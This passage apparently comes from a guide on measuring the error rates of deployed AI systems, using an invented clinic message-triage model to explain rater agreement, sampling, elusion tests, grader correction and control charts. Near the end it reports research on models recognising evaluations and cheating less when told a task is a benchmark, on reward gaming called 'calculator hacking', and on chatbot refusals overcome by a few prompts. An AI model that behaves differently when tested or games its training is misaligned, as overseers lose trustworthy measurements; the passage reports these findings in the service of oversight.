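A target should limit both missed hazards and false alarms. In the closest real counterpart to the invented example, *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI set-ups on 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 165 of the messages described a hazard. Basu and colleagues had fixed two targets in advance. To work without a clinician, a system had to catch at least 80% of hazards and clear at least 80% of harmless messages. No set-up or combination did both, and the most balanced single tool reached 59% on each.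 If clinicians would review whatever it flagged, a system only had to catch at least 80% of hazards. Two arrangements met this looser target, but they flagged 729 and 878 of every 1,000 messages, so they would have saved the clinicians little reading. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test, but they could meet a target that ignores false alarms just as easily, by flagging most messages.

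### Whether the experts agree with one another

A 5% limit means little if the physicians can't agree on which messages are urgent. To find out, several of them label the same messages without seeing the model's outputs or one another's labels. Suppose two physicians label 200 messages:

| | B: urgent | B: routine |
|---|---|---|
| **A: urgent** | 6 | 4 |
| **A: routine** | 4 | 186 |

They agree on 192 messages, or 96%. But two people who each marked 5% of messages urgent at random would also agree on most of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the formula as

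κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here Pₑ is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58. Perfect agreement would give 1, and agreement no better than chance would give 0.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each category is. If both physicians had marked half of the messages urgent, kappa would have been 0.92 with the same eight disagreements. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes critics who consider this a flaw, since kappa gives raters no credit for correctly recognizing that most cases are routine. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found an alternative called AC1 to be much steadier than kappa. AC1 is 0.96 for the table above.

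The clinics would learn more from the counts than from either coefficient. The two physicians agreed on only 6 of the 14 messages that at least one of them called urgent. If physician A's labels were correct, physician B would have missed 4 in 10 urgent messages. The clinics could not fairly hold a model to a 5% limit with labels like these.

The three physicians who labeled messages for Basu and colleagues did better, reaching a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.82 on whether a message described a hazard. At that level, any two of them would still have disagreed on roughly 55 of the 2,000 messages, a third as many as there were hazards. They also worked for the same clinical network, so some of their agreement may reflect shared habits. Their kappa was 0.76 on the kind of hazard. *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises checking kappa for each category separately,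 because an overall figure can hide a category on which raters disagree.

Gatto and colleagues asked the easier question of which of two patients should get attention first. Two annotators agreed on 17 of 20 pairs, but with so few pairs the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 97%. Ranking also leaves the harder decision of where to set a cutoff for later, and a ranked inbox has no miss rate until someone chooses one.

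### Settling disagreements and freezing the reference set

The two physicians next go through the eight disputed messages together. Some disagreements will be careless mistakes, and others will come from a gap in the rules, for example if one physician opened the patient's chart and the other read only the message. Annotators told Gatto and colleagues that they often used the chart to decide between two patients who seemed about equally urgent, so the rules should state what labelers may consult. The physicians should then label a new batch to test whether they agree on messages they haven't discussed.

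They also need a procedure for disagreements that discussion can't settle. Basu and colleagues used a majority vote, then a senior physician if there was no majority. Three reviewers answering a yes-or-no question always produce a majority, so the senior physician matters only for questions with more possible answers, such as which of eight actions to take. Another option is to set a default, and in the clinics the safer default would be to count an unresolved message as urgent.

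The cases with settled labels become the *reference set*, on which the clinics test every version of the model. Once the set is frozen, nobody changes a label or a rule without recording a new version, the date and the reason. The clinics should keep the original labels so that disagreements stay visible. They should exclude any message they used to draft the rules or tune the model. Basu and colleagues set their thresholds on separate messages and froze them before running the 2,000 test messages. They also listed their departures from the registered plan, including reporting thirteen set-ups instead of the planned six, but they did not change their targets.

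### Criteria drift

People often discover their standards only while applying them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's outputs. In the assigned task, the model had to pick out the names of people, companies and the like from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria by grading, which the researchers called *criteria drift*.

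Participants' criteria drifted as they added new ones for new kinds of fault and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model did. Two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only most of them to be. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

This was a small study of developers with little at stake, but people in other settings revise their standards too. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant whose scoring criteria included blood loss added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more dangerous for children. Participants in the *iRULER* (2026) study found logical flaws in their own grading rules once they applied them to real writing.

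Some of this may not be learning. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much people are refining what they value and how much they are reacting to the outputs in front of them. When its participants wrote criteria while reviewing outputs, some themes came up less often, possibly because the examples had narrowed their attention. Physicians who wrote their rules while reading one model's mistakes might cover refill requests in detail but overlook a fault that this model doesn't have.

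Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors. The teaching experts who helped write the evaluation criteria found the repetitive tasks tiring, and they struggled to design the criteria because their knowledge of AI was limited. Short sessions with a technical colleague would probably help.

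### Mapping the rules

Software can show experts what their rules would do. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built on cases, concepts and rules. A case is one input together with the model's output. A concept is a group of cases that the expert describes in words, such as "medical advice", and a language model finds the cases that fit. A rule attaches an action to concepts, such as removing the graphic details from any output that contains both violence and graphic details. A physician in the invented clinics could define "refill request" and "chest symptom", see which past messages contain both, and write a rule that marks all such messages as urgent.

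Twelve AI safety experts at Apple tried the tool in one-hour sessions and wrote 24 rules. Of the 31 concepts they defined themselves, 28 were distinct, which suggests that an expert working alone would leave gaps. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the tool leads to better rules. The software matched cases to concepts with 85.8% accuracy, which is good enough for exploring but too rough for measuring a 5% miss rate.

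Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, extended the idea to groups. They had watched nine mental health experts draft rules for OpenAI's models over 19 workshops, without a model that followed the rules to try them on. One expert worried that a good-looking rule might have unforeseen consequences. PolicyPad lets experts write rules together and immediately see how a model behaves under them. When 22 experts in mental health and law tried it, 40 of their rules (52%) contained something missing from existing policies such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, compared with 10 (18%) with a simpler version of the tool, though other experts rated the two sets of rules about equally. The participants also rarely challenged one another, so there is good reason to have physicians label messages separately before they meet.

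Both tools produce rules about how a model should treat particular kinds of cases. The clinics would still have to decide how often the model may break those rules.

### Learning or excuse-making

These tools show people outputs while they write, but the clinics can still record expectations in advance if they use separate messages for drafting and for checking results. The physicians draft and revise their expectations freely using one batch, much as content moderators run trials of a new rule. They then date and sign the document before looking at results from other messages.

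The order matters because people can find an excuse for almost any failure. Suppose the physicians saw the first week's results before writing anything down. Even if they were honest, they might agree that nobody can judge a four-word message and leave it out, which would turn 3 misses in 20 into 2 in 19. Next they might leave out the message with the regional word, since the vendor never promised to handle dialect. That would leave 1 miss in 18, or 5.6%, and the model would look almost acceptable.

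Some changes are right even when results prompted them. The person who added age to blood loss had a reason that was about patients and would have held whatever the software did, but the developers who went from "all" to "most" proper nouns were adjusting to the model. A useful test is whether the physicians could defend a change to someone who didn't know the model's score. Adding the regional word to the list of terms for fainting would pass, but raising the limit for Spanish speakers to 15% because their messages are "harder" would not. A change must also apply to every similar message, so if four-word messages no longer count, the ones the model caught must be removed too.

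*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. A language model compares the experts' comments with an existing list of criteria, keeps or strengthens each criterion, and adds new ones only where the comments expose a gap. This prevents anyone from loosening a criterion to suit the outputs, but it leaves no way to correct one that was too strict.

Sometimes the written rule is wrong. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes scoring separately whether an AI's advice follows policy and whether evidence supports it, partly because a policy can be out of date. In a small trial, the two scores differed for 51% of outputs. If new research showed that patients with some symptom could safely wait, the clinics should relax their rule, even though this would improve the model's score. They should then report the results under both rules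 and test the new one on messages that nobody has yet examined.

### When experts disagree about what is right

Discussion can't settle every difference, because some are about what people are owed rather than how to read a message. Feng and colleagues saw this when their starting materials asked each group to draw on real professional practice. The therapists wrote their own techniques into the rules. Some of the lawyers objected that legal ethics rules don't apply to an AI, and one added that if they did, the model could not even begin to suggest answers.

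Suppose five physicians in the invented clinics disagree about messages from patients who say they have run out of blood pressure tablets. Three think these messages can wait and two think they can't. By the majority's standard, a typical week has 100 urgent messages and the model misses 7. The minority would count 20 more messages as urgent. If the model marks 15 of those as routine, it misses 22 in 120, or 18%.

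Majority rule produces a single answer. It works well when disagreements come from slips, since several people seldom make the same one, but badly when the minority knows more. If only one of three physicians recognizes the regional word for fainting, the other two will outvote her.

The clinics could instead report both figures, as a miss rate of 7% to 18% depending on how one counts the blood pressure messages. Unlike the uncertainty from a small sample, this range won't narrow with more data. But the clinics may not need to decide how to count those messages, because both figures are above 5% and the model fails either way. Basu and colleagues mark the labels that their senior physician decided, so others can run a related check by repeating the analysis on unanimous cases alone. That check probably overstates a model's accuracy, because unanimous cases are likely to be easier.

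If the range ran from 4% to 15%, someone would have to choose a definition. Medical training doesn't settle how much risk patients should bear to save nurses time, so the choice belongs to an accountable body, such as a clinic board that includes patients. Green's proposal for public review of government algorithms rests on similar reasoning. The board should publish its reasons, and the overseers should apply its definition even if they disagree with it, so that the miss rates don't depend on who did the labeling. The physicians who lost the vote can still ask the clinics to track the blood pressure messages separately, so that the board finds out if those patients come to harm.

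## Sampling the outputs and estimating error rates

Once they have agreed labels, the physicians in the invented clinics can estimate how many urgent messages the model misses by reading a sample of the messages it marked routine.

Suppose the vendor updates the model, and the number of messages it flags (marks urgent) drops from 283 a week to 160. That breaks the clinics' rule on output rates, which allows no fewer than 200. The drop could mean fewer false alarms or more missed emergencies. This is what has happened, though nobody at the clinics can see the whole table:

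| | Urgent | Routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 93 | 67 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 1,833 | 1,840 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The update was an improvement because it cut false alarms from 190 to 67 a week while recall stayed at 93%. Clinics soon learn how many of the flagged messages were urgent, because nurses open them, but nobody records which of the other 1,840 messages should have been flagged as urgent.

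### Why flagged and appealed cases mislead

Flagged messages are the easiest to review because someone has already read them. They give the model's *precision*, the share of flags that are right, which is 93 in 160, or 58%. But a team that reviewed only flags could see precision rise after the update without knowing whether the model had missed 7 urgent messages or 70.

Complaints and appeals reveal some missed cases, but they are a poor basis for estimating an error rate because so many patients never complain. If one of the seven patients phones, the clinics learn of one miss but cannot tell whether there were two or fifty. Complaints might also double just because the clinics put a link on their website. A published error rate for content moderation has the same problem if it comes from appeals rather than a random sample. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals avoided this problem by picking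 judges' draft decisions at random for quality review.

### Random, stratified and risk-targeted samples

In a *simple random sample*, every output has the same chance of selection. Software should make the draw, because a physician who tries to pick messages at random may take them all from Monday morning. The error rate in the sample then estimates the rate in the whole, with a calculable uncertainty. The drawback is that readers spend most of their time on common cases. A random 250 of the 2,000 messages would include about 12 urgent ones and, on average, fewer than one urgent message that the model missed.

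For a *stratified sample*, the clinics divide the outputs into groups, or strata, and draw randomly within each. Flagged and unflagged messages are natural strata. Since nurses already read all the flagged messages, the physicians can focus entirely on the 1,840 unflagged ones.

The clinics could also divide the messages by language. Suppose that each week 340 of the unflagged messages are in Spanish, 3 of them urgent, and 1,500 are in English, 4 of them urgent. A random sample of 250 would include about 46 Spanish messages, but the clinics could instead choose to read 125 in each language. After ten weeks, the physicians would have found about 11 missed urgent messages in Spanish. Each one represents 340/125 = 2.72 messages, which gives an estimate of 30 missed. Allowing for chance, the miss rate for Spanish speakers would be between 9% and 23%, clearly above the 5% limit. Simple random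 samples of the same total size would have included only about 4 of the missed Spanish messages, giving a wider range of 6% to 28%.

If one week's sample contained two urgent messages, both in Spanish, the weighted estimate would be 2 × 2.72, or about 5 urgent messages missed in all. Ignoring the weights and multiplying 2/250 by 1,840 would give about 15.

For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post requested guides for addresses in every US county. This design is good for finding places where chatbots fail. But if every county counts equally, a rural county with a few hundred voters has as much weight as Los Angeles County, which has millions, so the error rate reflects the average county more than the average voter.

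A *risk-targeted sample* takes outputs from where faults seem most likely or would do the most harm. The physicians might read every unflagged message that is under five words long, mentions the chest or comes from a new clinic. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, collected 2,400 chatbot answers about voting in ten states. It chose the states partly for recent rule changes, lawsuits and past controversies over how they run elections. This is a sensible way to look for outdated answers, but it can't give an error rate for the whole country.

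Targeting can even mislead reviewers about whether a system is getting better or worse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared random and targeted samples. The researchers drew real ChatGPT conversations uniformly at random, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehavior and later checked the predictions against real use. For comparison, they used real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the targeted prompts, which is hardly better than chance. OpenAI suggests in its summary of the method that this happens because people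 build such tests around failures they already know about.

For GPT-5.4, the random sample did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly where rates had really changed.

The physicians can combine the two purposes if they record each message's chance of selection. They might read every unflagged message that scored just below the model's threshold and a random one in ten of the other unflagged messages, then count each message from the second group ten times when estimating the error rate. They should not skip the second group, because the model may give a very low score to a message that uses an unfamiliar word for fainting.

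A rate applies only to the list from which the sample was drawn, whatever the sampling design. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among other things, and they say their rates best describe the remaining traffic. If the clinics' export drops messages with photographs, even a large sample from it won't show how the model handles a picture of an infected wound.

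### What a clean sample allows

Now suppose the physicians read a random 250 of the 1,840 unflagged messages and find nothing urgent. It would be natural to conclude that the model misses almost nothing. But the chance of a clean sample when 7 of the 1,840 are urgent is

(1 − 7/1,840)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

(The formula ignores that the sample uses up part of a limited pile. Allowing for that gives 36%.) A model that exceeds the clinics' 5% limit would therefore produce a sample with no errors in roughly two weeks out of five.

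A sample with no errors can show how high the model's error rate could be. If a share *p* of the unflagged messages is urgent, a random sample of *n* of them contains no urgent messages with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a result as surprising if its probability is below 5%, so the highest plausible *p* is the one where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, then, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*.

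For 250 messages the limit is 1.2%. Applied to 1,840 messages, that is about 22 missed, so recall could be as low as 93/(93 + 22), or 81%. The same reasoning extends to samples that contain a few errors:

| Urgent messages found in the 250 | Chance of this result | Estimated missed | Could be as many as | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 0 | 22 | 81% |
| 1 | 37% | 7 | 35 | 73% |
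| 2 | 18% | 15 | 46 | 67% |

Even when the sample contains one urgent message and the resulting estimate of seven is correct, the sample can't rule out that the model misses a quarter of urgent messages.

To show in a single week that the model stays within the 5% limit, the physicians would have to read about 830 of the 1,840 unflagged messages and find nothing urgent. Over ten weeks, they could reach the same confidence about the whole period by reading about 110 unflagged messages a week and finding nothing urgent. This is another reason for defining the limit over ten weeks.

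### The elusion test in litigation

Lawyers have argued over this kind of sample for more than a decade. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents that are *responsive*, or relevant to the other side's requests, and a company may have millions of emails to search. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some of the documents, and software uses the labels to rank or classify the others. Eventually the lawyers stop reading and set the remaining documents aside. In an *elusion test*, they draw a random sample from this remainder and count the responsive documents that the search missed. The physicians' sample of unflagged messages is an elusion test, and the true elusion rate is 7 in 1,840, or 0.4%.

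Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack explained in their 2013 glossary of technology-assisted review that a low elusion rate can mislead when relevant documents are rare. In their example, 1% of a million documents are relevant, and a search returns 10,000 documents, none of them relevant, yet the elusion rate is only 1.01%. Likewise, a model that flagged 160 of the clinics' messages at random would leave about 92 urgent ones among the other 1,840, an elusion rate of only 5%. Elusion therefore isn't very informative until it is converted into recall.

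Grossman later served as special master, a court-appointed expert, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case against poultry companies in a federal court in Illinois. The court's order of January 2018 set out a validation protocol that goes further than an elusion test. A party that used software to exclude documents had to draw a random sample of 3,000:

- 500 documents that its review had identified as responsive
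- 500 that human reviewers had read and rejected
- 2,000 that the software had excluded, so that nobody had read them

A lawyer who knew the case then labeled all 3,000 documents without being told which pile each came from or how anyone had labeled it before. The producing party weighted the results by the size of each pile to estimate recall. The protocol described recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but a review could still be adequate below that range or inadequate above it. Adequacy also depended on whether the missed documents were new and important or merely duplicated what the other side already had.

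In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, a drug-pricing case from the same year, the defendants planned to search by keyword and objected to sampling the documents that the keywords did not match. The magistrate judge ordered the sample as a reasonable check on whether the search had worked.

The clinics could borrow much of the *Broiler Chicken* protocol. Physicians who know that the model marked every message in front of them as routine may start to read them all that way, so it helps to mix in some flagged messages and hide the model's labels. It also helps to sample the flagged messages that human reviewers rejected, because a nurse may wrongly decide that a correctly flagged message can wait. Such mistakes make recall for the whole process lower than recall for the model.

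The recall that courts tolerate is too low for a clinic, where 75% would mean 25 missed emergencies a week. Lawyers can test a lawsuit's fixed collection of documents once, but a clinic has to keep testing because messages keep arriving and the vendor keeps changing the model.

### Correcting an AI grader

Experts' reading time limits how many outputs they can grade, so many organizations have a second AI system grade the outputs. This system can grade every output, but it makes mistakes, and grading more outputs does not remove them. If experts also grade a small random sample, their grades can be used to correct the system's total.

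Suppose the clinics' software also writes a one-line summary of each message for the nurses, and a summary is bad if it leaves out something a nurse needs. An AI grader reads all 2,000 summaries in a week and marks 120 of them bad, or 6.0%. The physicians grade a random 400 of the same summaries without seeing the grader's verdicts. They mark 32 bad (8.0%), while the grader had marked 22 of those 400 bad (5.5%). In the shared subset, then, the grader's rate was 2.5 points too low. The corrected estimate adds that gap to the grader's overall figure:

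6.0% + (8.0% − 5.5%) = 8.5%

Survey statisticians have long called this a difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a general version for machine learning in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023).

The physicians could have reported 8.0% from their own sample without the grader, but using the grader can make the estimate more precise. Suppose the physicians and the grader disagreed on 18 of the 400 summaries, with 14 that only the physicians marked bad and 4 that only the grader did. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the physicians' sample alone. To get the same precision without the grader, the physicians would have had to read about 660 summaries. The gain depends on how often the two agree. If they had disagreed on more than about 30 of the 400, this simple correction would have made the estimate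 less precise than the physicians' own.

The method rests on several assumptions:

- The shared subset is a random sample of the outputs in question. If the physicians grade only summaries that nurses complained about, the gap they measure will not apply to the rest.
- The grader works in the same way on the subset as on everything else. A new version of the grader, or new instructions for it, requires a new subset.
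- Nobody has tuned the grader on the subset. Otherwise it will agree with the physicians better there than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.
- The physicians' labels are the right standard. Any error they share ends up in the corrected figure.

The correction also applies only to the total. A grader that is nearly perfect in English and poor in Spanish could have the same average gap of 2.5 points, so adding 2.5 to each language's rate would be wrong for both. Each slice needs its own subset. The correction also estimates only how many bad summaries the grader overlooked, without identifying them.

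### Outcomes that arrive late

A physician can label a message on the day it arrives, but it may take weeks to learn whether the patient was in danger. Suppose that among missed patients who end up in hospital, half are admitted within a week and the rest within a month. If the clinics compare last week's messages with last month's, hospital admissions will seem to have fallen by half until the later admissions come in. The clinics can avoid this error by following every message for the same time, say 30 days, and leaving newer messages out of the outcome figures until that time has passed. In the meantime they can use the physicians' labels, and later check how well those labels predicted who came to harm.

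Outcomes also depend on what the clinics did. If a nurse sends a patient with chest tightness to the emergency room and doctors prevent a heart attack, the records show a patient who was fine. An overseer who judged by outcomes alone would count the flag as a false alarm. So for flagged messages, a physician's reading of what the patient wrote is often better evidence than the outcome.

### Rare, severe harms

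The clinics' "never" rule covers messages about suicidal thoughts. Suppose the physicians want to be confident that the model sends such a message to the routine queue less than once in 10,000 messages. By the rule of three, they would need a random sample of 30,000 messages with no such error, which is as many as the clinics receive in 15 weeks.

A more efficient method is to estimate separately how often a risky kind of message arrives and how often the model mishandles it. Suppose an earlier count shows that about 1 message in 1,000 mentions suicidal thoughts, or two a week. The physicians write 300 test messages that mention such thoughts in the varied and indirect ways patients do, and run them through the model. If the model flags every one, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate for such messages. The overall rate of harm from these misses is then at most 1%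 of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. This is a tighter bound than 30,000 real messages could give, but it holds only if the model treats the invented messages as it would treat messages from real patients.

That condition can fail badly. Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 in predicting the rate of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process that had appeared in an earlier model. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, for example in how software tools behaved, rather than from the conversations they had sampled. They calculate that with a perfectly faithful environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

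### When the test differs from real use

The same condition was central to a dispute over chatbots and voting in the fall of 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarizes interim results from a test of seven AI services commissioned by Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most popular autocomplete suggestions and asked about 63 closely contested races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. On those questions, Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

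Using real searches was a good choice because it stopped the researchers from inventing questions they expected the chatbots to fail. But 13.9% is the error rate among the answers they collected. The share of voters who got a wrong answer would depend on which service they use and where they live. If most asked ChatGPT, the share would be nearer to one in ten.

NPR reported the results on November 2 in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that part of the research had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through both the developer interface and the website and found them comparable.

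Anthropic's objection is legitimate in principle, because answers from a developer interface are a sample of a slightly different product, and a larger sample would not correct for that. But anyone can test the objection. The researchers could put the same questions to both versions on the same days, have graders judge the answers without knowing which version produced them, and publish both error rates. An internal comparison that outsiders can't examine is weaker evidence, though it is stronger than a company's statement that safeguards *may* have been off.

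NPR also ran a small test with three imaginary New York voters and five chatbots. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but four produced lists after two or three prompts. OpenAI complained that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is true of any risk-targeted test. The test showed that mild pressure can overcome the refusals, but three imaginary voters are too few to show how often this happens. Anthropic reported that in one week in September, about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. That figure helps estimate how many people are affected, but it doesn't measure what Claude does once someone asks.

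An AI system can also create a gap between test and use if it recognizes tests and acts differently in them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models before release, describes several growing obstacles to oversight in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026). In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. In earlier work on whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked to.

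A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently, and there is less evidence about behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports a quick experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This is a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, if the effect is general, error rates from tests that models can recognize will be too low. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that developers should routinely publish this kind of comparison. Anthropic reported signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in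 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but cheema found little evidence of the effect's direction or size.

When a model recognizes a test, the results are a sample of its behavior under examination, and a larger test only measures that behavior more precisely. Developers have started to check for this recognition by counting how often a model mentions being tested, both in tests and in ordinary traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates in both, except in tests of attempts to talk the model out of its rules. These counts miss cases where the model suspects a test but doesn't mention it.

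The clinics have a simpler protection for most of their work, because physicians draw their sample from last week's real messages. The model had already sorted those messages and could not have predicted which ones would be read. The 300 invented messages about suicidal thoughts lack this protection, and a capable language model might well recognize them as a test if they are all neatly typed and arrive in one batch on a Sunday night. The physicians can reduce the risk by copying the spelling, length and digressions of real messages and adding the test messages to the week's ordinary traffic a few at a time. A hidden mark on each test message would keep nurses from trying to follow up with an invented patient.

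## Building a dashboard that separates change from chance

The samples give the clinics' physicians an error rate for one stretch of weeks. To notice drift, they need the same figures at regular intervals, and they need to know how much each would vary by chance alone. A dashboard collects such figures on a page, but many dashboards ignore chance. Kudrna and colleagues cite a survey of board papers from 30 English hospitals, in which nearly half of the papers contained no control charts.

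### Choosing the indicators

Software can count far more things than anyone can act on. Chrusch and Martin (2016), in *Quality Improvement in Critical Care*, describe how a group of Canadian intensive care specialists and administrators narrowed its list of indicators. The group looked for indicators that were useful, feasible and reliable, and that someone could act on. It settled on 22 after several rounds of discussion and voting. Eighteen intensive care units then tried to supply the data, but fewer than half could report on patient satisfaction or staff turnover. Even defining a bed took significant discussion. Where possible, units submitted counts instead of rates so that a central office could calculate every rate the same way.

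The clinics could manage with six panels:

| Panel | What it shows | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input mix | Messages by language, clinic and length | Spanish messages getting shorter after farmworkers start texting |
| Output rate | 160 of 2,000 messages flagged, or 8% | A vendor's update, or a change in the patients |
| Errors by slice | Urgent Spanish messages missed over ten weeks: about 30 of 200, plausibly 9% to 23% | A fault hidden by an overall recall of 93% |
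| Calibration | How many flagged messages should be urgent according to the model's own probabilities, beside how many were | Overconfidence |
| Override rate | 67 of 160 flags downgraded by nurses | Where nurses and the model disagree |
| Example cases | Ten random messages behind each figure, and every breach of the "never" rule | What the numbers mean for patients |

The input mix and output rate are available the same day, but error rates aren't available until physicians have read a sample. The early panels are therefore best for deciding when to investigate further. For example, when flags fell from 283 a week to 160, an unchanged input mix would have suggested that the vendor's update caused the drop, rather than a change in the patients.

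For the calibration panel, the clinics add up the probabilities the model gave its flagged messages. If the total is 93 but nurses find only 70 of those messages urgent, the model has become overconfident. The check is weaker for unflagged messages, because an urgent message that the model wrongly gives a probability near zero adds almost nothing to the total.

### What override rates can and cannot show

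Override rates are attractive because they take almost no effort to collect. *AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes an oversight system based on them, modeled on public health, where Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer decades before anyone knew the molecular mechanism. Similarly, an institution would record what the AI recommended and what the expert did, then look for kinds of recommendation that experts keep rejecting. A loan officer might see a warning that a new recommendation resembles 500 earlier ones that colleagues overrode.

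The proposal also records what the expert did instead, which is probably its most useful feature. A high override rate on refill requests shows the clinics only that something is wrong, but if the records show that nurses keep moving the same kind of request from urgent to routine, the vendor has something specific to fix.

An override shows only that a nurse disagreed with the model, and the nurse may be wrong. If nurses judge every flag correctly, they override 42% of them, down from 67% before the update. Suppose the rate then falls to 30%, or 48 of 160 flags in a week. The model may have improved again, or the nurses may have started to trust it too much. To find out, physicians could label a random sample of flagged messages without seeing what the nurses decided. If they estimate that 67 of the 160 flags are still false alarms, the nurses are accepting about 19 false alarms each week.

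A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed the discriminatory model as closely as the fair one, so their override rates would not have differed between the two. Override rates also don't cover the urgent messages that the model fails to flag.

A later version of Tempest-Walters's proposal acknowledges some of these problems. Experts look harder at high-stakes cases, which can raise the override rate there even if the AI is no worse. They also see scores from a second AI system, which grades each recommendation against policy and evidence, and a low score may itself prompt an override. The later version therefore tests the scores mainly against what happens to people afterward, and gives less weight to overrides.

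Its workflow can also miss a mistake that both systems make, because the interface offers the override button when either score is medium or low and records "no override" when both are high. The expert then gets no prompt, and the record shows agreement. The proposal's overrides have not yet been tested live; its small demonstration reconstructed them from a published set of fictional rheumatology cases.

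### Building a control chart

The physicist Walter Shewhart designed the control chart in the 1920s to help factories decide which variations in their products deserved attention. Mohammed, Worthington and Woodall (2008), in *Plotting basic control charts*, adapted the instructions for healthcare staff. The version for a yes-or-no outcome is a *p-chart*, where *p* stands for proportion. The clinics could build one for the share of messages flagged:

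1. **Choose one rate and one interval.** Here it is the percentage of messages that the model flags each week.
2. **Find the usual level.** Suppose the model flags 8% on average in the 20 weeks after the update. Earlier weeks don't count because they describe a different version of the model.
3. **Calculate the standard deviation**, which measures how far chance typically moves the weekly rate. For a proportion *p* among *n* messages it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 2,000 messages, that is √(0.08 × 0.92/2,000), or about 0.61 percentage points.
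4. **Draw the limits.** Three standard deviations on either side of 8% gives 6.2% and 9.8%, or 124 to 196 flagged messages.
5. **Plot each week in order**, and mark the date of every model update and every new clinic.
6. **Apply rules that were fixed in advance.** A common pair is to investigate if one point falls outside the three-standard-deviation limits, or if two of three successive points fall more than two standard deviations from the center on the same side.

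For a clinic that receives 400 of the messages, the standard deviation is 1.36 points and the limits run from 3.9% to 12.1%. A weekly rate of 11% would be a clear signal for the whole group but within the limits for that clinic.

Setting the limits at three standard deviations reduces false alarms. With limits at two, an unchanged model would set off an alarm in about 1 week in 22, or two or three times a year on every chart. *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* (Cordier, Le Thien and colleagues, 2024) puts the false-alarm risk for the pair of rules above at 0.44% per point, which adds up to 8.5% over 20 points. On a weekly chart, that means at least one false alarm in about one year out of five.

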